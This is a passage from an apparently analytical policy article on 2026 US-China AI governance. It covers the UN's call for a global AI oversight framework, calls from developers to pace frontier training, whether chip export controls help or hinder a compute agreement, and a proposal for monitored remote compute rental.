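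Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework could include limits on compute, but the request doesn't require them. The request fits Beijing's stated preference better than Washington's. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

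**Developers' calls for pacing.** In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those tools might include ways to verify compute. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed letting the government block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would restrict how American developers use their compute. Neither the proposed rules nor the voluntary White House accord would limit how much compute they own.

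Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Because one company can do little alone, supporters of pacing want rivals, including Chinese ones, to slow down too.

### Do export controls help or prevent an agreement?

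In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). But he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

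Some supporters of the controls think the restrictions give the United States something to trade. China wants more compute, and Washington could offer chips in return for Chinese limits on dangerous training. Tencent's complaints about the November rule suggest that Chinese developers still value access to American chips.

The US government has not tried to make this trade. Greer kept chips out of the talks, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that sees its lead as protection can't easily give up part of it to get an agreement. If China imported the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in storage in Hong Kong, a 6:1 American lead would shrink to about 5:1. But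 Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, so China might not offer much in return for them.

Others argue that the controls convince Beijing that calls for restraint are a way to keep China behind. Chinese officials have said much the same in public. Asked about Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". After the remote-access rule came out in November, the ministry accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Earlier in the year, according to Asia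 Times, Chinese state media and commentators had predicted that Washington would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI. By December the United States had restricted remote access, as Amodei had asked, but his waiting period for American developers was still only a proposal.

These statements are also part of the bargaining, so they may exaggerate how much the controls affect China's willingness to cooperate. China agreed to the incident channel after four years of chip controls, and to the promise on military AI two days after threatening countermeasures. In October, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The controls have therefore not stopped China from cooperating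 when it has to give up little. A limit on compute would require it to give up much more, and China would have good reason to reject a freeze at 6:1 even if the United States had never restricted chips.

The export controls could help an agreement only if the United States were willing to relax them in return for commitments it could verify. Renting out computing power would suit such an exchange better than selling chips. The United States could license Chinese developers to use monitored data centres abroad if they gave notice of large training runs and accepted outside tests. Billing records would show how many chips they used, and the operator could end their access within hours if they broke the terms, whereas an H200 chip sold to a company in Shenzhen would keep working for years. BIS already reviews remote access case by case, so it might be able to add such conditions without a new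 law. But Chinese developers would have to trust their most valuable work to data centres under US oversight, and American developers would probably have to accept similar checks before Beijing saw the arrangement as fair.
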